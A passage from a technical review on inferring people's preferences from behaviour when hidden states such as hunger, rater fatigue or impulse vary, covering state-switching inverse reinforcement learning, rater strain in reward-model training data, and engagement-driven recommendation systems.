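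The guarantee holds only if the agent follows the softmax choice rule and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the exact probability of every action in every environment state at every time step. In practice, the analyst would have to estimate the action probabilities from records of behaviour. The paper tests this with simulated agents whose rewards change five times over 50 steps. The algorithm found about one change on average with 200,000 journeys, 3.5 with a million, and all five in every test only with eight million.

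A person would have to repeat the same day for about 22,000 years, becoming hungry at the same moment each time, to supply eight million journeys. With less data, the method finds too few switches, so it would tend to merge the rewards for hunger and fullness into one. Even when it finds the right intervals, several rewards may fit the behaviour within each one, and the algorithm picks one of them.

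### Who chooses and names the states

All of these methods require the analyst to choose either the number of internal states or a criterion for selecting it. Zhu and colleagues used a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters, and it favoured two rewards for the thirsty mice. Sheng and colleagues used three for the same experiment, both because they wanted to compare their results with SWIRL's and because they describe the gains as levelling off from four, although the scores continue to improve. In another experiment, where nine mice had to learn which of two spouts gave water, Zhu and colleagues found that two and three rewards were both reasonable, and chose three because it made more biological sense.

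Zhu and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because researchers can decide how fine a distinction they need. That is reasonable for a biologist who wants a useful summary, but riskier for an assistant that serves a person differently depending on the state it infers.

The analyst also chooses the names. Ashwood and colleagues named their goal maps "water" and "home", after places, while Zhu and colleagues called similar patterns "thirsty" and "tired", after the condition of the mice. But nobody measured tiredness, and a mouse might return to the entrance because it is tired, because it has drunk enough or because it feels safer there. Similarly, if a delivery app found that a customer alternates between two ordering patterns, the cause could be hunger or her children being home every other week.

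The app could check whether the inferred state is really hunger by asking some customers how hungry they are when they order. If their answers did not match the inferred state, the app should not treat that state as hunger, however well it predicted what they bought.

A hidden state may not reflect a different preference. In the experiment with two spouts, Zhu and colleagues labelled one of the three patterns "disengaged". After a mistake, a mouse in this state chose almost at random, and it was right 64% of the time, compared with 86% when it was exploiting what it had learned. The method represents this as a different reward. A simpler explanation is that the mouse still wanted water but had stopped paying attention. Similarly, a tired person might choose differently because they want something else or because they are making more mistakes.

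Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to name states by treating the reward itself as random. For each action, their method estimates the possible rewards and how likely each one is. Applied to the snack chooser, such a model would not need a label for hunger to represent a snack that is sometimes worth more than fruit and sometimes less. Without that label, however, an assistant could not use the model to decide which snack to bring at three o'clock.

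### Whether the person foresees the change

In the equations of Ashwood et al., Zhu et al. and Sheng et al., the long-run value of an action depends only on the reward that is active now. These models therefore also implicitly assume that a thirsty mouse plans as if it will always be thirsty, even though its reward will soon switch in the model. In the projection bias formula, this corresponds to a weight *a* of 1. The algorithm that looks for the fewest switches makes the opposite assumption, that the agent knows every change in its reward in advance, which corresponds to a weight of 0.

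The estimates from snacks, drug doses and coats were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, so neither assumption fits people well. If the weight is 0.4, Schilbach's burger buyer will pay up to $2.60 while hungry for a burger she will eat when full. A model that assumes she has no foresight would infer that the burger is worth $2.60 to her when she is hungry, but it is really worth $5 to her then. A model that assumes she has perfect foresight would infer that it is worth $2.60 to her when she is full, but it is really worth $1 to her then.

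This matters much more for orders placed a week ahead than for a mouse that takes a few seconds to reach the water, because the mouse will probably still be thirsty when it gets there. An analyst could add the projection bias formula to these models, but would then have to estimate *a* together with the rewards and the hidden states, or take its value from an experiment.

### From mice to people

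None of these studies infers hunger, fatigue or mood from a person's choices. The closest is Sheng and colleagues' test on recordings of people controlling robot arms remotely. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments. This shows that the method can find structure in human behaviour. But the phases are stages of a task that the operator presumably intended to complete from the start, and they don't indicate whether the operator was tired. Kim and colleagues studied human pedestrians and drivers, but they modelled each person as having one fixed reward and let only foresight vary.

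People also leave less data than mice in a maze. Sheng and colleagues had 119,000 steps from ten mice, while someone who orders lunch every working day makes about 250 choices a year. Hunger may also change between one order and the next, and a state that lasts for so few choices would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

A company could get more data by pooling its customers' orders, but it would risk mistaking differences between people for changes within one person. If half of the customers always order salad and half always order burgers, a model that ignores who placed each order could infer a "salad state" and a "burger state", although nobody's tastes change. To avoid this, the company would need repeated choices from each customer, preferably with several made close together.

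Measuring the internal state, even occasionally, avoids much of this difficulty. An analyst who asked people how hungry they were when they ordered could fit a separate reward for each state directly, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for their worms. The analyst would still have to decide which reward to act on when they conflict.

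## Rater states in the preference data that train reward models

A company that pays people to compare chatbot answers could record how long they have been working, what they have just read and how they feel. This would be easier than finding out how hungry a delivery app's customers are, which would require interrupting them. Preference datasets rarely include such information about raters, so a reward model has to fit one score per answer to labels that raters gave in many different conditions.

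### One reward for calm and strained raters

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, the gap between a rater's scores for two answers depends on her internal state. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap in each state into a probability that she prefers one answer to the other, and the reward model learns the single gap that would produce the average of these probabilities.

Suppose calm raters score answer A one unit above answer B, and strained raters score B two units above A. Calm raters pick A 73.1% of the time, and strained raters pick it 11.9% of the time. If 65% of the labels come from calm raters, A wins 51.7% of them (0.65 × 73.1% + 0.35 × 11.9%), and the reward model places A 0.07 units above B. But the average difference in utility favours B by 0.05 units (0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05).

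The two averages disagree because strong preferences have a limited effect on the labels. If strained raters preferred B by one unit, they would pick A 26.9% of the time. Doubling their preference lowers this to 11.9%, and even the strongest preference can't lower it below zero. In this example, averaging labels and averaging utilities give different winners when between 62% and 67% of the labels come from calm raters. Outside this narrow range they give the same winner, but the learned gap can still be far from the average gap.

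Neither average is automatically the right target. If strain only distorts judgment, the correct gap is the calm raters' one unit, and the reward model has lost almost all of it. If strained raters notice a real fault in A that calm raters miss, B may be the better answer. The formula also measures preferences relative to how randomly a rater chooses, so a strained rater who makes more random errors will appear to have weaker preferences even if she cares just as much.

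### When the effects cancel and when they persist

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe a simpler version. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater picks a given answer, f the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The answer then wins a share of labels equal to

p₀ + fδ

The effect fades like noise only if δ averages to zero across raters. Otherwise the shift fδ remains, even if raters work independently and become strained at different times.

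Mood effects that average to zero in raters' utilities may still distort the labels. Suppose that answer A has an average lead of one unit over answer B, and that one mood adds two units to this lead while an equally common mood subtracts two. The average lead is still one unit, but raters pick A 95.3% of the time in the first mood and 26.9% in the second. A wins 61.1% of labels overall, so the reward model learns a lead of only 0.45. It ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the strength of the preference by more than half.

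Shared working conditions can make raters' labels correlated, which does not change the average shift fδ but makes it harder to estimate. Suppose that 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. A standard formula from survey research divides the number of labels by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among the raters who train chatbots.

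A small shift in the labels can have a larger effect on the chatbot. If strain raises an answer's share of labels from 50% to 53%, the answer's score from the reward model rises by 0.12 relative to the alternative. In an idealised version of the final training stage, this multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving that answer instead of the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

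### A hypothesis and an audit plan

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. They have not measured whether strain changes preference labels, and the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have described repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support. Strain could carry over if the same people also compare chatbot answers, or it could arise during rating itself when prompts concern abuse or suicide.

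The paper makes five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
2. Chatbots trained on affected labels show this validating style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least when they ask neutral questions.
3. Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma and least on neutral ones.
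4. When a user is distressed, affected chatbots offer far more validation relative to advice.
5. When a message calls for a judgment between support and refusal, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots lean towards supportive engagement.

Only the first prediction is about the raters themselves, and outsiders can't test it without companies' private data. The audit plan therefore examines chatbots, using 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety cases. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model, then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences offering advice.

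A pilot would apply this to three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B, saved at successive stages of training. It would check whether the measurements are reliable and whether the predicted features occur together and distinguish distressed prompts from neutral ones.

As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, the pilot cannot show that strained raters caused anything. Tülu is also an odd model in which to look for their influence, because another chatbot, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons in its preference training. Any influence from human raters would have had to pass through GPT-4o first. The second prediction would be hard to interpret even in an audit of other models, since a company may deliberately train its chatbot to comfort a grieving user more than someone asking for a train time.

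Preference data with timestamps and rater identifiers would allow a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's labels should drift during a session and after a run of distressing prompts, and raters who share working conditions should drift together. If labels remain stable after controlling for topic, chatbot version and changes in the instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

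### Why a third answer can reverse the ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model that isn't given the hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another. With more than two answers, the model can therefore rank one answer above another that wins most direct comparisons between the two. The result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

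Suppose raters make no random errors. Calm raters, who give 65% of the labels, prefer A to B and B to C. Strained raters, who give the rest, prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others in 65% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 65%. B beats A in only 35% of comparisons but always beats C, so its average is 67.5%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most labels comparing the two favour A. Without C in the dataset, the model would have scored A higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen even when the majority in every pair favours the answer with the higher average utility.

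An answer's Borda count is also its average percentile among all the answers across the hidden contexts. An answer that strained raters rank last therefore counts the same whether they find it unbearable or only like it slightly less than the others. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. These users' labels train the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be useful, because catering to the raters with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

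The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise to each answer's utility, drawn from the same reasonably behaved distribution. Momentary distraction might add noise of this kind, but tiredness that makes raters dislike reading would not, because it lowers the utility of all long answers together.

A better training method can't solve the problem in general from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for every method there is some set of raters whose average utilities it will rank wrongly, even with unlimited labels. In their setting, a comparison shows which answer a rater preferred but not by how much.

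### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. The reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, it learns a mean μ and a variance v, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. An answer that raters sometimes love and sometimes hate should receive a high variance. To summarise a whole dataset, they divide the variance of the means by the sum of that variance and the average v. The result, r², is close to 1 when hidden context matters little.

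They tested this on a dataset in which raters had sometimes looked for the more helpful answer and sometimes for the less harmful one. The model was not given the criterion used for each comparison. Its r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value correctly indicated that information was missing, but a developer can't tell from a low r² whether the cause is conflicting instructions, tired raters or lasting differences between people. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although a tired rater is equally tired when she reads both answers.

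Developers can use the range to avoid answers that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. When another version of their method ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's range, that rate fell to 13%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. If developers used the same approach for rater states, it would tend to reject answers that strained raters strongly dislike, whether strain had made the raters notice a real fault or had distorted their judgment.

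### How often raters contradict themselves

If passing states affect labels, people should sometimes change their minds when they compare the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but in such a small sample this difference could easily be due to chance.

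A repeat rate of 68% does not show that anyone's preferences changed. A rater who has an 80% chance of picking A each time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Some participants may also have called the answers equally good the second time instead of reversing their choice.

An annotator's consistency depends heavily on the task. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, had two annotators label some examples twice without telling them which. One kept the same label for 61 of 80 repeats and the other for 67. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.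 Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality.

Annotators were much less consistent in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where they identified techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long labelling project. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because the annotators were learning the task.

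In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person rated very similar items. In the PRISM dataset of chatbot conversations, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

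Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores for the greeting as a non-attitude, a response from someone with no real preference to report. They attribute other changes to preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A change of mood could also produce either pattern, so these examples cannot show how much of the inconsistency comes from internal states.

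In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap could be a ceiling effect, since the ratings of someone who scores almost everything near 100 cannot vary much. The comparison is also between different people, so it does not show that anyone becomes more lenient when tired.

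Asking raters to confirm their choices would catch few errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They did not report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected.

### Fatigue, time of day and distressing material

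Self-contradiction shows that labels vary, but not that fatigue or distress is the cause. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in timestamped labels from three students who judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh.

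The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but their speed did not predict whether they agreed about a tweet. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over the project, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that two of the students were working on autopilot. Shuffling the final labels at random would produce runs of about 1.6, so a change in the mix of tweets could explain some of that growth.

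The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students worked. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and apply similar standards. If so, the high agreement is less reassuring, because people in the same state could agree on a label that none of them would give the next day. Other explanations are possible. The students may have discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from each other, and the longest gaps were in the later batches, when agreement was falling anyway.

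Labelling can change how people feel. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated 100 online comments, half of which contained hate speech. Among those who saw the original wording, the average score for emotional balance fell from 12.0 to 2.0, and the fatigue score rose from 2.6 to 9.1. The whole session lasted about an hour. Software that hid the targets of the comments or softened the insults did not measurably reduce these changes.

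Park and colleagues did not include a group that labelled harmless comments, so their study cannot separate the effect of hate speech from the effect of an hour's work. They also did not report whether people's labels drifted as their mood worsened, so that step in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis still lacks evidence.

One annotator in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* called 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change looks more like a difference between days than fatigue building up during a sitting. But the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, and the annotator's standards may have changed for some other reason.

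Evidence on time of day is even weaker. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to annotators' mood, fatigue and preferred time of day, but the researchers found no figures in the literature for how much fatigue affects particular tasks. They had to assume the size of the effect in a simulation, for instance by reducing an annotator's performance by 2% each time they reached another workload threshold.

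### What each remedy can detect

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labels they held back from training. This check will miss a bias that also affects the held-back labels, and it is not very sensitive even to random errors. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did much more damage when the reversed labels came from the closest comparisons than when they came from the clearest ones. A rater's passing state also seems most likely to change the choice in close comparisons.

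Repeated comparisons can reveal a bias if developers look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose raters make the same comparisons once when rested and once after several hours of work. Random changes should favour longer answers as often as shorter ones. If 32% of labels change, a standard test would need about 700 repeated comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of six percentage points. It would need only about 110 to detect a shift of 15 points, one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrative values. A company that collects tens of thousands of labels could collect enough for either.

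Ghafouri and colleagues recommend also asking equivalent questions in different words and swapping the order of the answers. These checks can expose raters who choose carelessly and preferences that depend on wording, but they can't identify a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

The order of questions can substantially change how people label text. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) thought that the other texts in a batch might have influenced repeated ratings. Randomising the order of items stops these influences, and fatigue, from falling mainly on one type of prompt, but it does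 not remove them. If raters are tired for half the day and prefer short answers when tired, the combined labels will still lean towards short answers.

Timestamps are an easy way to look for drift. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recorded how long annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. The researchers kept the labels of one unusually fast annotator, partly because this person was a professional reader and partly because they worked at a steady pace throughout. A steady pace is evidence against rushing at the end, but a person's taste could change while their pace stays the same. Annotators also become both more tired and more practiced as they work. Developers can separate the two effects by comparing labels from the end of one day with labels from the start of the next, because a night's rest should reverse fatigue but not learning.

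Response times for individual labels could provide some of the missing information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. But the students who labelled tweets more than halved their time per tweet, so a developer who treated faster responses as stronger preferences would mistakenly conclude that their opinions had become much stronger. Comparing each response with the rater's usual speed in that session would reduce this error, but would not help if fatigue slowed some kinds of comparison more than others.

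Developers could also ask raters how tired or upset they are and include the answer in the reward model. In the example of calm and strained raters, the model could then learn both gaps, and the developer could use the scores for calm raters. The analysis should compare each rater's choices across her own states, because people who are often tired may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Raters would need to be sure that they wouldn't lose work for admitting they were tired.

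A more flexible model might not need an explicit measure of tiredness. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to read example comparisons before scoring an answer and adapt to the preferences they show. Additional examples raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. A developer could give such a model examples from rested raters, but Hong, Tang and Wang did not test this, and someone would still have to find out which raters were rested.

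Breaks are meant to change the rater's state rather than correct for it. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends that people label hateful text for no more than three hours a day and take regular breaks, mainly to protect their wellbeing. The evidence on what to do during breaks is mixed. Park and colleagues cite one study in which pleasant videos improved the mood of people labelling car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing images did not help people moderating abusive text.

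Having raters label the same comparisons again on another day may catch them in a different state, but it doubles the cost of each comparison and won't reveal a strain that lasts for months. Assigning breaks at random would be more informative, because the developer could measure the effect of a break by comparing how raters who have just rested and raters who have kept working label the same comparisons.

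## Impulse and considered preference in recommendation data

Raters who compare chatbot answers know they are giving an opinion. Someone scrolling through a feed late at night also produces training data, but she is only passing the time. The platform records what she clicks and how long she stays, and usually learns to show her more of whatever held her attention. Its records don't show whether she was absorbed, bored or too tired to stop.

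### A feed that runs on after the user has had enough

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that optimizes for engagement to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or she may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

Their model splits the user into two systems. The reflective system values each item at v while its interest lasts, and that interest continues after each item with probability q. Each item also takes the place of something else she could have been doing, which is worth W. The impulsive system responds only to the item in front of it. With probability p, an item appeals to it and she moves straight on to the next one. The reflective system can make her leave only when an item doesn't have this appeal.

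A session therefore has two parts. Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. After that, she stays only as long as impulse carries her, which is p/(1 − p) further items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses W each time. Adding the two parts gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system foresees all this, and she stays away from the platform if her expected net utility is negative.

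Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items on average and gains half a point from each. The platform then makes its content harder to stop watching, without making it any better:

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Expected items | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 5 |
| **0.5** | 11 | 4 |
| **0.8** | 14 | 1 |
| **0.83** | 15 | 0 |
| **0.9** | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

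Viewing rises with every change until she suddenly quits. A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would have no warning that she was about to quit, even if it aimed only to improve her welfare. It could also have reached the same average session length of 14 items by showing content that held her interest for longer, with p at zero and q at about 0.93. Her net utility would have been 7 instead of 1.

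Kleinberg and colleagues treat p as a property of the content, but it may also depend on the user's internal state. If p is 0.5 when she is rested and 0.8 when she is tired, and she visits equally often in each state, 56% of the items she views will come from tired sessions. Viewing data would then overrepresent the state in which she has less control.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

Maximising viewing works well if little of the content appeals to impulse and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound on how much the user can lose in this case. If p never exceeds 0.1, v always lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the session that is best for her averages ten items, she loses less than 0.6 points out of a possible 5 or so.

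Both conditions matter because, even without impulse, a platform can lengthen sessions by padding its content. In the example, ten items worth 1.5 each give the user a net utility of 5. Stretching the same kind of tutorial over twenty items worth 1.2 each lowers this to 4.

An appeal to impulse isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop watching is often more enjoyable too. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every increase of 0.1 in p. Net utility then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, but falls after that and reaches zero when p is about 0.9. The right amount of temptation depends on how much enjoyment comes with it, which session lengths alone don't reveal.

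Changes to a feed's design can provide some of the missing information. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective system a chance to end the session. If many people leave at that moment, impulse was probably keeping them there. In the 14-item example, replacing one item in ten with a break that has no value and doesn't affect her interest would raise net utility from 1 to 1.3. On the feed that doesn't appeal to impulse, the same breaks would lower it from 5 to 3.9, because they waste her time.

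### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) extends the argument to most algorithms that learn from human behaviour. Developers train these algorithms to predict what people do, but usually hope to learn something about people's minds, such as what they want or know. The paper compares behaviour to a sonar echo. A submarine commander can use an echo to work out how far away an object is only because physics relates the echo's return time to distance. Inferring a preference from a click likewise requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks, which collecting more clicks doesn't provide.

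Developers of algorithms that read X-rays normally train them on radiologists' diagnoses. One review suggests that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm that predicts diagnoses perfectly would also reproduce the errors radiologists make when tired. Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no such algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

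Their main evidence from social media is a 2022 audit of Facebook, which Ludwig and Mullainathan ran with two other researchers. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the posts. In India they found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

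The researchers attribute the gap to automatic behaviour, because they found no such gap in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more carefully. That comparison is suggestive, but choosing a friend also differs from reading a post in other ways. The researchers found more direct support in a laboratory experiment, where people's choices seemed to become more biased under time pressure.

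Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. People may click on a headline without thinking, but reading the whole article takes more deliberation. If a type of article attracts many clicks but few complete readings, the clicks probably overstate how much people want it. Giving more weight to complete readings would reduce this error without removing it, since even the most deliberate behaviour on record may be partly automatic. To correct for the remaining bias, an analyst has to assume how it would keep shrinking with more deliberation.

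A partial correction can be worthwhile even without a full theory of what users want. People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and engineers improved rankings by allowing for this. But those engineers could measure where people looked. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a user's impulses from her values, so each of the methods below has to add an assumption.

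### Return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) study whether users return. They assume that an impulsive session may bring a user back soon afterwards but that this effect fades quickly, while a worthwhile session raises the chance of a return visit over a much longer period.

They express this as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of later events. If τ is the time since a past visit, the rate at which the user arrives is

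μ + Σ [I·d₁·exp(−d₁τ) + U·d₂·exp(−d₂τ)]

The sum runs over all past visits, and μ is the rate at which she would arrive anyway. I and U are the average numbers of further visits that a visit triggers directly through impulse and through utility. Both depend on what she saw. The decay rates are d₁ and d₂, and d₁ is larger.

Suppose that a session of celebrity gossip has an impulse effect I of 0.4 and a utility effect U of 0.1, with decay rates d₁ of 4 per day and d₂ of 1 per day. Immediately afterwards, impulse adds 1.6 visits per day to the arrival rate and utility adds only 0.1. Two days later, utility adds about 25 times as much as impulse, although impulse triggers four times as many visits overall. The timing of a user's returns therefore contains information about both.

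Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would identify both effects if the decay rates differ, the platform knows the features of its content, and that content varies enough. They also assume that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which is restrictive because real recommendation systems constantly react to people's visits.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. It recovered what the users valued and chose content with nearly the highest possible utility. When impulse and utility conflicted even slightly, recommendations based on the two combined achieved only about half that utility. When the effects of impulse and utility decayed at the same rate, the method could not tell them apart. One of these tests used about a million visits by a single simulated user, so a real platform would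 probably have to pool the records of similar people, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

The method separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption, and it fails most clearly for habit. Someone who opens an app on the bus every morning may keep returning for years without enjoying it, and the method would count those visits as evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction. Weeks of low mood could have a similar effect if she returns because she is lonely. The method can also underestimate utility, because a person who finds a job through a website has good reason not to come back.

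Agarwal and colleagues reply that other studies find a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention, so return visits should, on average, indicate usefulness. This is plausible if a platform only observes return visits, but less safe if it tries to increase them. As they note, a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session so tempting that people keep coming back on impulse.

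### Asking people what they want

A platform can also ask users what they would ideally like to choose. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommendation system around people's actual preferences and another around these ideal preferences. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences received somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to say their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more.

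The willingness to pay matters because the other benefits are self-reported. A person who has just been offered what she says she ought to want may feel obliged to say that it did her good, but that feeling is less likely to make her willing to pay for it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm showed people more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

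*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a study in which young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds gave them about as much exposure to opposing views as the feed that maximised engagement. Their rankings also overlapped less with the engagement feed than random rankings did. If their stated preferences had been mere noise, the overlap should have been about the same as for random rankings. The participants seem to have moved down some of the items that engagement ranking moves up.

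Because surveys are expensive, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small one to find out whether longer viewing is good or bad on a particular platform. Their equations imply that comparing long sessions with short ones could mislead the platform. In the 14-item example, sessions that happen to last 30 items leave the user about 4.4 points better off on average, while those that last ten leave her 0.3 points worse off, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which her own interest lasted. The platform might therefore decide to make the feed harder to leave, although removing the feed's pull on impulse would raise her average utility from 1 to 5. It would do better to assign people at random to different versions of the feed and survey each group.

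Stated preferences are a good guide only if people can predict what they will value when they watch, and their internal state when they answer a survey can distort that prediction. A viewer surveyed on a Sunday afternoon may ask for documentaries without considering how tired she will be on Friday night, when a comedy would do her more good. Sated employees in Read and van Leeuwen's study made the same kind of mistake about snacks. Asking the viewer again on Friday would help, but the platform might then receive two different answers and have to decide which to follow.

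### Estimating each shopper's projection bias

If forecasts are biased, a platform could try to measure the bias and correct for it. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, do this for shoppers who want one product, such as a video game, and can buy it alone or in a discounted bundle with another. The bundle is worth buying only if the shopper is likely enough to want the second game later. If the true probability of this is n, Li and Zhao assume that she perceives it as

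n^α

where α is partly specific to her and partly to the main product. She forecasts correctly if α is 1. If n is 0.3, an α of 0.5 makes the probability seem to be 0.55, and an α of 2 makes it seem to be 0.09. The model uses a separate coefficient for the probability that she will not want the second game. It also allows for how she perceives discounts, then predicts her purchase with the softmax choice rule.

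Li and Zhao report that their model predicts purchases better than earlier methods. But to interpret α as a bias, they need to know n, and they have no record of what shoppers later wanted. They estimate n from the ratio of bundle purchases to main-product purchases, averaged over all shoppers.

This assumes that the average shopper forecasts correctly, which is doubtful if projection bias is widespread. Suppose the ratio is 0.4 but only 20% of buyers play the second game. The method would treat a shopper who expects a 40% chance as unbiased, though her true α is about 0.57. It could also misclassify an unusual taste as a bias. For example, a collector who really will play every game looks like someone who overestimates her future interest.

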